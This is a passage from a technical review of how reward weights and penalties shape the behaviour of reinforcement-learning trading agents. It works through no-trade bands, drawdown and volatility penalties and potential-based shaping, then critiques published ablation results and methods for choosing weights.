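An agent that starts in cash loses $c + k$ of reward for each unit it buys, so it stops buying at $(\mu - c - k)/(2\lambda\sigma^2)$. With a true cost of 0.0002 and no added penalty, it stops at 0.75. Every 0.0001 of turnover penalty lowers that position by 0.25, and at $k = 0.0003$ the reward is highest if the agent stays in cash. Yet a position of 0.75 would have an expected profit of 0.0225% after true costs, or USD 22.50 a day on USD 100,000.

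An agent that already holds a large position faces the same charge for selling. It sells only if its position is above $(\mu + c + k)/(2\lambda\sigma^2)$. Between the two limits lies a no-trade band, in which the best action is to do nothing:

$$\frac{\mu - c - k}{2\lambda\sigma^2} \;\le\; x_0 \;\le\; \frac{\mu + c + k}{2\lambda\sigma^2}$$

| True cost $c$ | Turnover penalty $k$ | Buys up to | Sells down to |
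|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.0002 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0 | 2.50 |

A turnover penalty discourages reducing risk as much as taking it on. In the last row, an agent that starts in cash stays there, but one that starts with a position of 2.4 also keeps it, even though that is nearly twice the best position without costs.

The band also depends on volatility. If $\sigma$ falls to 0.005 and nothing else changes, the band for a true cost of 0.0002 and no penalty runs from 3 to 7. Weights that encouraged modest borrowing now encourage an agent in cash to buy three times the value of its account. Tests run only in volatile markets won't show this.

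The square in the risk term matters because many volatility penalties, apparently including Saidd's, are proportional to the standard deviation instead of the variance. For a steady position, the reward before costs is then $x\mu - v\,\sigma|x|$, where $v$ is the weight. Doubling the position doubles both parts, so no medium-sized position is best. The agent should buy as much as the other terms and the account rules allow if $\mu/\sigma$ is above $v$, and nothing if it is below. Saidd's $v$ is 0.01 per hour, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 when annualised over about 6,700 trading hours. His volatility penalty works like a minimum Sharpe ratio for trading at all, and the size of the position depends on other terms, such as margin use.

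Replacing the risk penalty with a strict limit on position size has a similar effect. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) proves that the best policy then switches between the largest allowed long and short positions whenever the forecast passes a threshold.

A penalty can also enforce a limit exactly if it is proportional to the size of the violation. *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (2017) explains that such a penalty prevents violations altogether once its weight is large enough. Suppose the owner wants a position of at most 1 in the example without costs. At a position of 1, increasing the position adds reward at a rate of 0.0005 − 0.0004 = 0.0001, so any weight above 0.0001 on the excess holds the agent at 1. A squared penalty would leave the position slightly above 1 whatever its weight, because it subtracts almost nothing for a very small excess.

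### Longer holding periods

The one-step model exaggerates the effect of trading costs, because the agent pays once to open a position but can earn from it for many steps. If the agent holds the position for $H$ steps with the same forecast, the cost per step is $(c+k)/H$. With $H = 10$ and $k = 0.0003$, an agent in cash should buy up to 1.125 instead of nothing. The turnover penalty would have to reach 0.0048, sixteen times as much, to keep it in cash. (Selling at the end costs the same again, which halves the total charge per unit, true cost plus penalty, that the trade can bear.)

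*Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* interprets a weight this way. Its method looks one period ahead to choose each trade and multiplies the trading cost by a "trading aversion" factor. One divided by that factor is roughly the number of periods over which the method spreads the cost. In the example, the turnover penalty raises the charge from 0.0002 to 0.0005, a factor of 2.5. A one-period trader with that factor would have to earn back its costs in less than half a day.

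A reinforcement-learning agent looks further ahead, and its forecast changes while it holds the position. *Equations and Shape of the Optimal Band Strategy* (De Lataillade and Chaouki, 2020) studies the same reward over a long run: forecast gain, minus a squared risk penalty, minus a cost proportional to the amount traded. It shows that the best policy is still a no-trade band, which always contains the position that would be best without costs. When the agent's position is outside the band, it trades only as far as the nearest edge.

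Their argument also explains where the edges lie. Suppose an agent at the lower edge buys slightly more. If the forecast strengthens first, the agent would have bought that amount anyway, so buying early adds no cost. If the forecast reverses first, the agent has to sell the extra amount and pays for both trades. The expected cost of the extra purchase is twice the trading cost multiplied by the probability of a reversal. The edge is where this equals the expected gain after the risk penalty.

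The more persistent a forecast is, the less trading costs should deter the agent from acting on it. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) notes that a forecast has to beat the full cost in a single step only when it carries no information about later steps. With persistent forecasts, the threshold for trading can grow as slowly as the cube root of the cost, in which case a cost eight times as high only doubles the threshold.

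*Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents learn the band that their weights imply. The simulated forecast kept 90% of its value from one step to the next, and the trading cost was four times the forecast's standard deviation. By the one-step rule, an agent in cash should wait for a forecast of more than four standard deviations, which almost never occurs. But a forecast of one standard deviation implies expected gains of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 standard deviations in total, which more than covers the cost of buying and selling.

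The agents learned this from rewards alone. Over 16 seeds, their average reward was 0.241 per step, against 0.254 for the reference, a near-optimal band that Chaouki and colleagues had tuned directly. The best agent's no-trade zone closely matched the reference. When they added realistic noise to the returns, the agents' average reward fell to 0.181. One of the agents trained with noise made a profit of 0.562 after costs, more than the reference's 0.492, but none matched the reference's reward. Reward here is profit minus the risk penalty, so that agent was taking more risk than the weights justified. The agents also learned to follow the forecast and limit costs before they learned to control risk, so stopping training early could leave an agent with oversized positions.

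These results come from a simple artificial market, but they suggest that the arithmetic is a useful guide to what an agent will learn, at least when the reward has three terms and the forecast is reliable. They also show that noise can keep an agent far from the policy that the reward weights imply.

### Comparing drawdown penalties

The drawdown weight is the easiest to misjudge, because the three forms of the penalty differ so much in size. Suppose an account falls 10% below its peak in one step. The table gives the total penalty, discounted to the step of the fall, with a weight of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99. Each figure is the one-step loss that would lower the reward by the same amount.

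| Form of the penalty | The account never recovers | It recovers after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Level, at every step | 50% | 10.7% |
| Increases only | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Signed change, discounted | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on the level of drawdown applies at every step the drawdown lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a lasting drawdown can add up to 100 times its one-step penalty, since $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. A designer who switches from penalizing increases in drawdown to penalizing its level, but keeps the weight at 0.05, could therefore make the penalty 100 times as strong.

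The level penalty also makes the agent more cautious at its peak but less cautious well below it, the reverse of what an owner who wants less risk after losses intends. At the peak, a loss adds to the penalty but a gain doesn't reduce it. Well below the peak, a gain reduces the penalty as much as an equal loss adds to it, so gains and losses both count for more. In the one-step model without trading costs, the best position for an agent 10% below its peak is 1.81 with a drawdown weight of 0.5, compared with 1.25 without the drawdown penalty. At the peak, the same weight makes cash the best choice.

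A penalty at every step can make ending the run worthwhile. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs, and by the same logic repeated penalties can favour shorter ones. Suppose Saidd's reward used a level penalty with a weight of 0.05, and the run ended at liquidation. An agent that moved permanently into cash at 60% below its peak would accumulate penalties totalling 3.0. If it gambled and lost, forced liquidation at 75% below the peak would subtract 2.0 for the flag, 0.375 for the further loss and about 0.04 for a final drawdown penalty. Before clipping, the agent would score better by losing more than a third of its remaining money than by protecting it.

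**Increases only.** This form charges for every falling step, even if the account recovers straight away. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation used above. The average charge per step for a fully invested agent at its peak, before weighting, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(-r, 0)] = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma) \approx 0.00374$$

where $r$ is the return, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The expected profit is 0.0005. Without other penalties or costs, cash is the better one-step choice once the drawdown weight exceeds 0.0005 / 0.00374, or about 0.13. That looks like a small weight beside a profit weight of 1, but over 100 steps the falling steps add up to about 37% of the account, while the expected profit is only 5%. Weights below the limit still have a large effect.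 With the risk term included and no trading costs, a drawdown weight of 0.05 reduces the best position from 1.25 to 0.78.

The limit also depends on the length of a step. If the agent trades the same asset in 24 hourly steps a day instead of one daily step, the expected profit per step falls by a factor of 24, but the standard deviation falls only by a factor of about 4.9. Small ups and downs that cancelled out within the day now count separately, and the limit drops from 0.13 to 0.026. A drawdown weight of 0.05, which was moderate on daily data, would make cash the better choice on hourly data.

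Saidd uses hourly steps and gives his drawdown component a weight of 0.05. If that component is the plain increase in drawdown, cash is the better one-step choice unless the trade's annualised Sharpe ratio is above about 1.6. Adding his volatility penalty raises this threshold to about 2.4. Both thresholds are high, but they come from a one-step calculation that assumes normal returns, and his other terms would change them.

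### Potential-based shaping

The zeros in the last row of the drawdown table follow from a general theorem about reward shaping. Reward shaping adds an extra reward to help an agent learn, but the agent may pursue that reward instead of the task. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate this with a simulated bicycle. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, moving forward and then back earns a net point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this kind of behaviour in 1998, when their bicycle agent rode in circles around its starting point because they rewarded progress and did not penalise riding away.

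The remedy is to take back on the return journey what the agent gained on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Adding this up over a run of $T$ steps cancels everything except the two ends:

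$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The second depends only on the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward of this kind can change the best policy in some environment.

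For a drawdown penalty with weight $\eta$, the potential is $-\eta D$, where $D$ is the current drawdown. Over the four hours of the example account, the discounted signed change with $\eta = 1$ gives penalties of 0, 4.86, −1.99 and −2.95 percentage points, which add up to zero after discounting. This term cannot make an agent accept lower profit for smaller drawdowns, however large its weight.

The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state alone, so the state has to include the current drawdown, as it does in *PPO-HRAP*. To keep the guarantee when runs end, the standard solution, given in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), is to set the potential to zero in every final state. For a trading agent, this oddly means that the formula returns the whole drawdown charge as a positive reward at liquidation.

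Cutting training into short runs can easily break this condition. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that such runs often stop in states with different potentials, which can change the best policy. Here the leftover term is a penalty on the final drawdown, multiplied by $\gamma^T$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^T$ is 0.37 after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000. The leftover term might suit an owner who cares about the final drawdown, but its strength would depend on the length of the training run.

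Potential-based shaping can still make learning faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each state is. A good potential therefore gives the agent better starting estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and does not automatically extend to neural networks like Saidd's.

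## What happened when terms were added, removed or reweighted

Designers can use arithmetic on the weights to describe the best policy under a reward, but the policy an agent learns also depends on the learning algorithm, the market data and chance. They therefore need experiments too, usually ablations, which switch components on or off and keep everything else fixed. Few researchers have published ablations for trading agents, and most of those are small.

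### Adding components in stages

Saidd trained seven agents to trade the euro against the dollar, adding reward components in stages. Variant r1 has profit alone, and r7 has all eleven components with the weights given earlier. He prints the settings of only those two variants, but charts in the March 2026 version of Saidd's paper label the other five:

| Variant | Component added | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Turnover |
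|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Profit only | 27.79% | 0.412 | 10.48% | 1,593 |
| r2 | Transaction burden | 12.20% | 0.237 | 8.60% | 1,742 |
| r3 | Drawdown | 41.20% | 0.638 | 5.44% | 1,489 |
| r4 | Volatility | 43.21% | 0.687 | 5.68% | 1,344 |
| r5 | Overtrading | 41.74% | 0.589 | 4.12% | 1,350 |
| r6 | Scaling | 24.58% | 0.410 | 7.70% | 1,200 |
| r7 | Full reward | 57.09% | 0.765 | 2.31% | 1,157 |

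"Scaling" presumably means the pyramiding and martingale penalties. If so, the last step adds four components at once: the holding incentive and the penalties for margin use, forced liquidation and constraint violations.

The full reward produced the highest return and the smallest drawdown, with 27% less turnover than the profit-only reward. But several components did not have their intended effect. When he added the transaction penalty, which should reduce trading, turnover rose by 9% and the return more than halved. The overtrading penalty left turnover almost unchanged. The drawdown penalty came with a smaller drawdown. The scaling penalties came with shallower pyramiding and martingale positions, but the maximum drawdown nearly doubled.

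The largest improvement came in the last step and is hard to explain. The r7 agent had no forced liquidations in its final evaluation, and action masking almost always keeps the violation penalty at zero. The remaining possible explanations are the holding incentive, the margin penalty, liquidations earlier in training, and chance.

Saidd interprets the uneven results as interactions between components, but they could also be noise, because he trained each variant with only one seed. He trained each agent for a million steps, equivalent to 50 passes through 20,000 hours of data, and evaluated it on the same hours. He set aside another 5,000 hours, covering 2025, but reports no results on them. The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the reward. Replacing Double DQN with the older DQN while keeping the full reward cut the return from 57.09% to 24.56%, a slightly larger difference than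 the gap between r1 and r7.

### Figures that do not agree

Some of Saidd's figures contradict each other. He reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.765 for r7, but dividing its reported annual return of 14.82% by its reported annual volatility of 4.11% gives 3.6. The same division reproduces his Sharpe ratios for buying and holding and for two rule-based strategies, so a risk-free rate can't explain the gap.

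The cause may be a mistake in annualising. The reported Sharpe ratio is too low by a factor of 4.7 for the Double DQN agent and 5.1 for the DQN agent, and treating hourly returns as daily ones would lower it by a factor of √24, or about 4.9. The drawdown also supports the higher figure. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.765, an annual return of 14.82% would imply volatility of 19%, and an account that volatile is very unlikely to go three years without falling more than 2.31% below its peak. If the same error affects all seven variants, their ranking still holds. But a Sharpe ratio of 3.6 after 50 passes over the same data probably reflects memorised prices more than skill.

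In a chart in the March version of Saidd's paper, the seven variants rank differently than in the table, with Sharpe ratios of 0.596, 0.508, 0.417, 1.114, 0.839, 0.273 and 1.274. The full reward is best in both, but adding the drawdown penalty raises the ratio from 0.237 to 0.638 in the table and lowers it from 0.508 to 0.417 in the chart.

A separate set of runs casts more doubt on the ablation. Saidd trained four agents that differed only in whether they could add to winning positions, losing positions, both or neither. The agent that could do both, run s4, seems to have the same set-up as r7, including the seed:

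| Run | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r7 | 57.09% | 0.765 | 2.31% | 1,157 |
| s4 | 13.08% | 0.355 | 6.79% | 1,484 |

Two runs with identical settings and the same seed should give identical results. He does not state which reward the s-runs used, so s4 may have had a different one, but its figures match none of the seven variants. The unexplained gap between the two runs, whose reported settings are the same, is 44 percentage points, larger than the 29-point change in return from adding ten components. The run with neither kind of addition lost 16.54%, even though the simpler three-action agent gained 33.21% on the same data.

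The martingale penalty has a weight of 0.12, against 0.05 for pyramiding, so the agent should add to losing positions less often than to winning ones. But in r7 the average depth was almost the same for both, at 0.169 for martingale additions and 0.173 for pyramiding. When profit was the only reward term, both depths were lower, at 0.121 for martingale additions and 0.113 for pyramiding. A chart of the Double DQN agent's actions in Saidd's March version shows 989 martingale additions and 1,099 pyramiding additions in about 20,000 hours.

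Judging by these counts, the penalties were probably tiny. If every martingale addition raised its component by 1, the penalties would total about 119, while a return of 57.09% adds only about 0.45 to the reward over the whole run. Either the components are on a much smaller scale, or the agent was very bad at maximising its reward. The simulator also may not check that a position is losing before it allows a martingale action, since Saidd lists only an open position, free margin and a limit on the number of additions as preconditions. Without that check, the action would be another way to enlarge any position.

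### Less drawdown, less return and more trades

Bertašius compared rewards under better conditions. He also traded the euro against the dollar, but in 15-minute steps, with five seeds and with the last 30% of the data kept for evaluation. The agent and the learning algorithm stayed the same, and only the reward changed. The table shows averages over the seeds, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

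| Measure | Profit only | Four terms | Sortino-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 9.27% ± 1.47 | 6.58% ± 1.11 | 2.17% ± 0.38 |
| Maximum drawdown, in money | 765 ± 108 | 396 ± 39 | 1,001 ± 15 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.14 ± 0.17 | 0.96 ± 0.28 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |
| Number of trades | 186 ± 76 | 959 ± 123 | 273 ± 46 |

The four-term reward subtracts penalties for volatility, transaction costs and drawdown from profit. It cut the maximum drawdown from about 7.6% to 4.0% of the starting account and lowered the return by 2.7 percentage points. Both differences are large compared with the variation between seeds, but the difference in Sharpe ratio is not, so the experiment doesn't show which agent earned more relative to its volatility.

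The Sortino ratio is a version of the Sharpe ratio that counts only losses as risk. In Bertašius's results, an agent rewarded on it had a larger drawdown than the profit-only agent and less than a quarter of the return. This contradicts his conclusion that risk-adjusted rewards lowered drawdowns.

What the four-term result means depends on its weights, which he describes in two ways. The text gives the ratio 1:10:1:5 for profit, risk, transaction costs and drawdown. The formula in his appendix lists the terms in a different order, which would give costs a weight of 10, drawdown 1 and volatility 5.

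His averages allow a rough check of which order of the weights is right. The four-term agent made 658 over about 25,000 steps, or 0.026 per step, but its average reward was 0.0145, so the penalties subtracted about 0.012 per step. The maximum drawdown was 4%, so an average of 1% is plausible. That average would subtract 0.05 per step with a weight of 5 and 0.01 with a weight of 1. The order in the formula, which gives drawdown a weight of 1, therefore fits better, provided he measures drawdown as a fraction in the reward.

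The fivefold rise in trades is surprising for a reward that penalises transaction costs. As noted earlier, his statements conflict on whether the simulator charges for trades. If it charged nothing, the comparison favours the agent that trades more. The four-term agent earned only 0.69 per trade on an account of 10,000, so a further charge of 0.007% of the account per trade would erase its profit. The profit-only agent earned about 5 per trade and would break even at about seven times that charge.

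Bertašius also saved a copy of each agent after each of 50 training episodes and reported results for the best copy, which he apparently chose by its performance on the evaluation data. This makes all the returns look better than an owner could expect, especially for rewards whose results vary a lot between episodes. The four-term agent's returns got worse after about episode 30, so a designer who used the last copy would have done worse than the table suggests.

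### A drawdown penalty and a preset rule

*PPO-HRAP* tested several rewards on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agents trained on data from 2010 to 2017 and were tested on data from 2020 to 2022, which includes the crash of March 2020. PPO and SAC are learning algorithms. The full method uses PPO with the four-part reward described earlier and takes 60% of every position from a preset rule.

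| Agent | Return, seed 42 | Drawdown, seed 42 | Mean return, five seeds | Mean drawdown, five seeds | Mean Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 17.60% | 34.10% | | | |
| PPO, profit only | 17.60% | 34.10% | 17.81% | 34.13% | 0.34 |
| PPO, variance penalty | 13.56% | 23.71% | −11.26% | 22.64% | −0.37 |
| PPO, static drawdown penalty | 5.91% | 9.51% | 5.75% | 35.54% | 0.13 |
| Full method | 27.62% | 18.47% | 27.25% | 18.76% | 0.62 |
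| SAC, profit only | 17.60% | 34.10% | 19.78% | 4.69% | 0.86 |

In the seed-42 results, the static penalty, which subtracts a fixed multiple of the current drawdown from the reward at every step, reduces the drawdown from 34.10% to 9.51% and the return from 17.60% to 5.91%. The Sharpe ratio barely changes, from 0.342 to 0.334. Keeping about 28% of the account in the fund and the rest in cash would have given a similar result.

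The static penalty's drawdown, however, averaged 35.54% over five seeds, slightly worse than buying and holding. In single runs on two other stock-index funds, QQQ and DIA, the agent with this penalty exactly matched buy-and-hold. The small drawdown in the main comparison therefore seems to be an exception, and in most runs the penalty did little to reduce risk.

The two sets of results can't both be right, because seed 42 is one of the five seeds. If one of SAC's five drawdowns was 34.10%, their average must be at least 6.8%, but the reported average is 4.69%. For the static penalty, if one drawdown was 9.51% and the average of all five was 35.54%, the standard deviation must be at least 13 points, but the reported figure is 3.2. The results for the full method agree with each other and vary little between seeds.

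Even so, the full method's success is only weak evidence about its reward, because the preset rule also determines part of each position. In the worst conditions, the rule calls for a short position worth 80% of the account, which could have helped a lot in the crash of 2020. *PPO-HRAP* tried giving the rule between 30% and 70% of each position, but it reports no run with the rule alone or with the same reward and no rule, either of which would have helped separate the rule's effect from the reward's.

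The full method also traded heavily despite its turnover penalty. Its turnover was 39 on QQQ, 56 on DIA and 51 on SPY, where buying and holding had a turnover of 1. At 0.1% per trade, trading SPY cost roughly 5% of the account over three years. The reported return already includes those costs, but higher costs in a live account would reduce it further.

SAC with a profit-only reward had the best average Sharpe ratio and the smallest average drawdown. If the averages are right, changing the algorithm reduced risk more than any penalty did. An owner who cared mainly about drawdown might prefer that agent to the full method, even though its average return was 7.5 points lower.

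### The starting policy

Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski found in *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) that the policy an agent starts from can also matter a great deal. Their agent decides only when to close short straddles on the S&P 500. In a short straddle, the trader sells two options, one that pays the buyer if the index rises and one that pays the buyer if it falls, and profits when the index stays near its starting level. The test data ran from 2024 to 2026.

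Before any reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to copy the closing times that would have been best in hindsight. They then used this network as the starting point for the agent and averaged the results over seven seeds:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| The copied policy alone | 35.57% |
| Reinforcement learning from the copied policy | 37.54% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.18% |

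Reinforcement learning raised the return by only 2 points when it started from a good policy. The choice of reward terms may therefore matter less, perhaps much less, for such an agent than for one that starts from scratch, as the agents in the other experiments appear to do.

### Agents that stopped trading

An agent can also respond to a penalty by not trading at all, which is the best choice whenever the penalty outweighs the expected profit. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* with three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, ETC and SUI. Every hour, their agents could move towards investing none, half or all of the account. The basic reward divides the return after costs by recent volatility and subtracts a penalty for holding the coin during a market crash. For one type of agent, which they call rational, the reward also subtracts penalties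 for volatility and turnover.

Aldridge and colleagues trained the rational agents with two algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE. The REINFORCE agent ended up holding nothing on AAVE and SUI, which they call a degenerate solution under a strong volatility penalty. The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the DQN agent kept trading on AAVE under the same reward.

Holding nothing may also have been close to the best policy. AAVE's average hourly return was about 0.006%, with a standard deviation of 1.06%. Without a useful forecast, an agent would gain almost nothing by holding the coin, and even a light volatility penalty would make cash the better choice. The REINFORCE agent that stayed active was trading ETC, which lost three quarters of its value over the two years of data.

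The evidence is weak in other ways. Aldridge and colleagues do not give the reward weights. They say in describing their method that they average results over five seeds, but their results section describes a single training run for each configuration. The test covers about 1,750 hours, or 73 days, per coin.

Market-making agents can also learn to avoid trading. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. The reward in *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) included a penalty on the square of the market maker's inventory, the assets it holds. The trained agent usually chose not to trade, and the inventory penalty strengthened this tendency. Its portfolio value converged towards zero, yet this still beat the standard market-making model used as the baseline. Comparing the agent's performance only with the baseline would not have revealed that it barely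 traded.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, Nand and Guney (2026) got the opposite result. They trained one market maker on profit alone and another with penalties for holding too much stock or too little cash. The profit-only agent had long periods of zero reward, apparently because it set prices that nobody would accept. The penalised agent kept trading, usually with a smaller gap between its buying and selling prices, and earned more in total.

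Nand and Guney suggest that the penalties kept the agent from running out of cash or accumulating stock that it couldn't sell. That could explain why it earned more when it traded, but not why the other agent stopped trading. The penalties are zero while stock and cash stay within their limits, so they don't directly reward trading. The difference could easily be chance, since Nand and Guney don't mention repeated runs with different seeds.

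The experiment also doesn't directly test a weighted reward, because the penalties are in the loss function, which the algorithm minimises when it updates the agent. The reported reward is profit alone, so the two agents' rewards are comparable. It includes only realised profit, so the results don't show any fall in the value of unsold stock. The prices were simulated with constant volatility, and each agent trained for 400 episodes of at most 200 steps.

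### A bonus for turnover

Aldridge and colleagues also trained an agent with the reverse of a turnover penalty. It received a bonus for every change in its position and gave less weight to later rewards. If $\kappa$ is the bonus per unit traded, $c$ the trading cost and $\hat\sigma$ recent volatility, each unit traded changes the reward directly by

$$\kappa - \frac{c}{\hat\sigma}$$

The cost counts less when volatility is high, so trading for its own sake earns the most reward in volatile hours. This fits the analysis of what drove the agent's choices, in which short-term volatility was one of the three most important inputs.

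The turnover agent had the fewest hours with a loss of more than 2%, possibly because an agent that keeps moving in and out of the market is invested only part of the time. However, those hours were the most tightly clustered. An agent with a bonus for following recent price trends had the most frequent losses of this size, but they passed quickly. These comparisons come from looking at charts of single runs.

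Aldridge and colleagues call the turnover agent a manipulator and discuss what its behavior implies for regulation. However, its trades could not affect prices in the simulator, so it could not manipulate the market. The experiment is better evidence about rewarding turnover than about manipulation.

### Comparing penalties with smaller positions

An owner can reduce drawdown without a risk penalty by shrinking the agent's positions. Halving them roughly halves both the return and the drawdown, so a penalty is useful only if it gives a higher return at the same drawdown. The last column of the table estimates the return from shrinking the profit-only agent's positions until its drawdown matched the penalised agent's. The estimate ignores compounding and interest on cash.

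| Experiment | Drawdown, profit only | Drawdown, with penalties | Return, profit only | Return, with penalties | Return from smaller positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saidd, r2 | 10.48% | 8.60% | 27.79% | 12.20% | 22.8% |
| Saidd, r7 | 10.48% | 2.31% | 27.79% | 57.09% | 6.1% |
| Bertašius, four terms | 7.6% | 4.0% | 9.27% | 6.58% | 4.8% |
| *PPO-HRAP*, static penalty, seed 42 | 34.10% | 9.51% | 17.60% | 5.91% | 4.9% |
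| *PPO-HRAP*, variance penalty, five seeds | 34.13% | 22.64% | 17.81% | −11.26% | 11.8% |

Compared with taking smaller positions, the results range from much better to much worse. Saidd's r7 result is the most impressive, but it was measured on training data, and an apparently identical run did not match it. The variance penalty reduced the average drawdown by a third but turned a profit into a loss.

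The comparison in Bertašius is the most informative of these because it uses five seeds and separate evaluation data, and changes only the reward. Its penalties produced a return about 1.8 percentage points higher than smaller positions did. The agent made five times as many trades with the penalties, so the advantage would disappear if each trade cost about 0.002% of the account more than the simulator charged.

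## Choosing weights, or replacing them with constraints

Most designers choose reward weights by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found the same practice in all eight self-driving projects whose researchers described their process. More systematic methods exist, but each requires the owner to supply an input such as a price, a limit or a way of comparing finished agents.

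### Putting the components on one scale

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that a component on a much larger scale can dominate the total even with a small weight. The reward in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* is an extreme case. It multiplies each day's profit, as a fraction of the starting account, by 0.0001 and subtracts 0.1 times the squared drawdown. At a 1% drawdown, the penalty is 0.00001 a day, and a 10% daily profit is needed to cancel it. At a 10% drawdown, the profit needed is 1,000% a day. If the code matches the printed formula, the best policy is close to holding cash.

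Normalising the components avoids this. The designer runs a reference policy, such as a profit-only agent, records every component and divides each one by its standard deviation. With equal weights, a typical move in one component then counts as much as a typical move in another. Calculating the divisors once is safer than using running statistics, which can shrink the penalty for each violation as violations become more frequent. Rare events need a different method, because a reference policy that never has a forced liquidation gives that component a standard deviation of zero.

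Cornalba, Scassola and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective reward generalization*, normalise all the components together. They trained agents to trade single assets using four measures of profit, and rescaled the vector of components $r$ with its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\Sigma^{-1/2}\, r}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The total reward $w \cdot \tilde r$ then has a variance of 1 whatever the weights $w$ are, which helps the network learn. But the matrix also mixes correlated components. Suppose two components, A and B, have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With the usual symmetric square root, putting all the weight on component A gives a reward of 1.49 times A minus 0.75 times B. An owner who asked for A alone would get an agent that avoids B. Two of the study's four measures, the average return and the Sharpe ratio over the same window, tend to rise and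 fall together.

Normalising only makes the components comparable in size. It can't tell the designer how much the owner cares about each one.

### Setting weights by hand

An owner can state preferences in money, using the exchange rates between components described earlier. Suppose an owner would give up USD 300 of profit to avoid a USD 1,000 fall from the account's peak. Taken literally, this sets the weight on drawdown increases at 0.3. In the earlier one-step model of a stock index, any weight above about 0.13 makes cash the best choice, so the agent would never trade. The weight is too high because the owner was thinking of a lasting loss, while the term also penalizes falls that are reversed the next day.

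Experts often forget how rewards add up. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to keep itself fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 most of the time, even though each number looks sensible on its own. About 83% of the participants judged states one at a time, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. In 53% of cases, the final reward failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid.

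Risk penalties can differ between assets. *Factor-MCLS* (Sun, Stefanidis and colleagues, 2025) keeps fixed coefficients on variance and turnover in the reward, and adds a separate training term in which the investor specifies a risk aversion for each stock.

### Searching over weights

The designer can also try many combinations of weights and keep the one that produces the best agent. Srivastava and colleagues describe a grid search over their four weights, which add up to 1. They train one agent for each combination and compare the agents' risk and return on historical data. They say the search shows how the weights make an agent more cautious or more aggressive. However, they don't report the weights they tried or the results, and they don't say whether the agents had already trained on the data used for comparison.

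The number of training runs in a grid search grows quickly with the number of weights. In steps of 0.1, four weights that add up to 1 have 286 combinations, and eleven weights, as in Saidd's reward, have 184,756. A grid this coarse also couldn't represent Saidd's weights, because the largest is 200 times the smallest. Srivastava and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimisation instead. It fits a model of how the score depends on the weights and uses it to choose the next combination to try, so it usually needs fewer training runs.

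Both kinds of search need a criterion other than the reward total, because totals can't be compared between different sets of weights. A search for the highest total would tend to put all the weight on whichever component has the largest values. A better criterion is the highest return among agents whose maximum drawdown stayed below 10%. Return and drawdown are both measured on validation data from a period the agents did not train on.

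Even with a good criterion, the search can select weights that did well by luck. A Sharpe ratio estimated from one year of data has a standard error of about 1. If 50 combinations of weights all produce agents with no skill, and their errors are independent, the best of the 50 will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 on average. With four years of validation data, the best will average about 1.1. Real agents trained on the same prices make similar trades, which reduces the effect, but the designer still needs a third period of data to test the selected agent once. Cornalba and colleagues kept a third period and found that performance on it was only loosely related to performance on the data they used to pick the best model.

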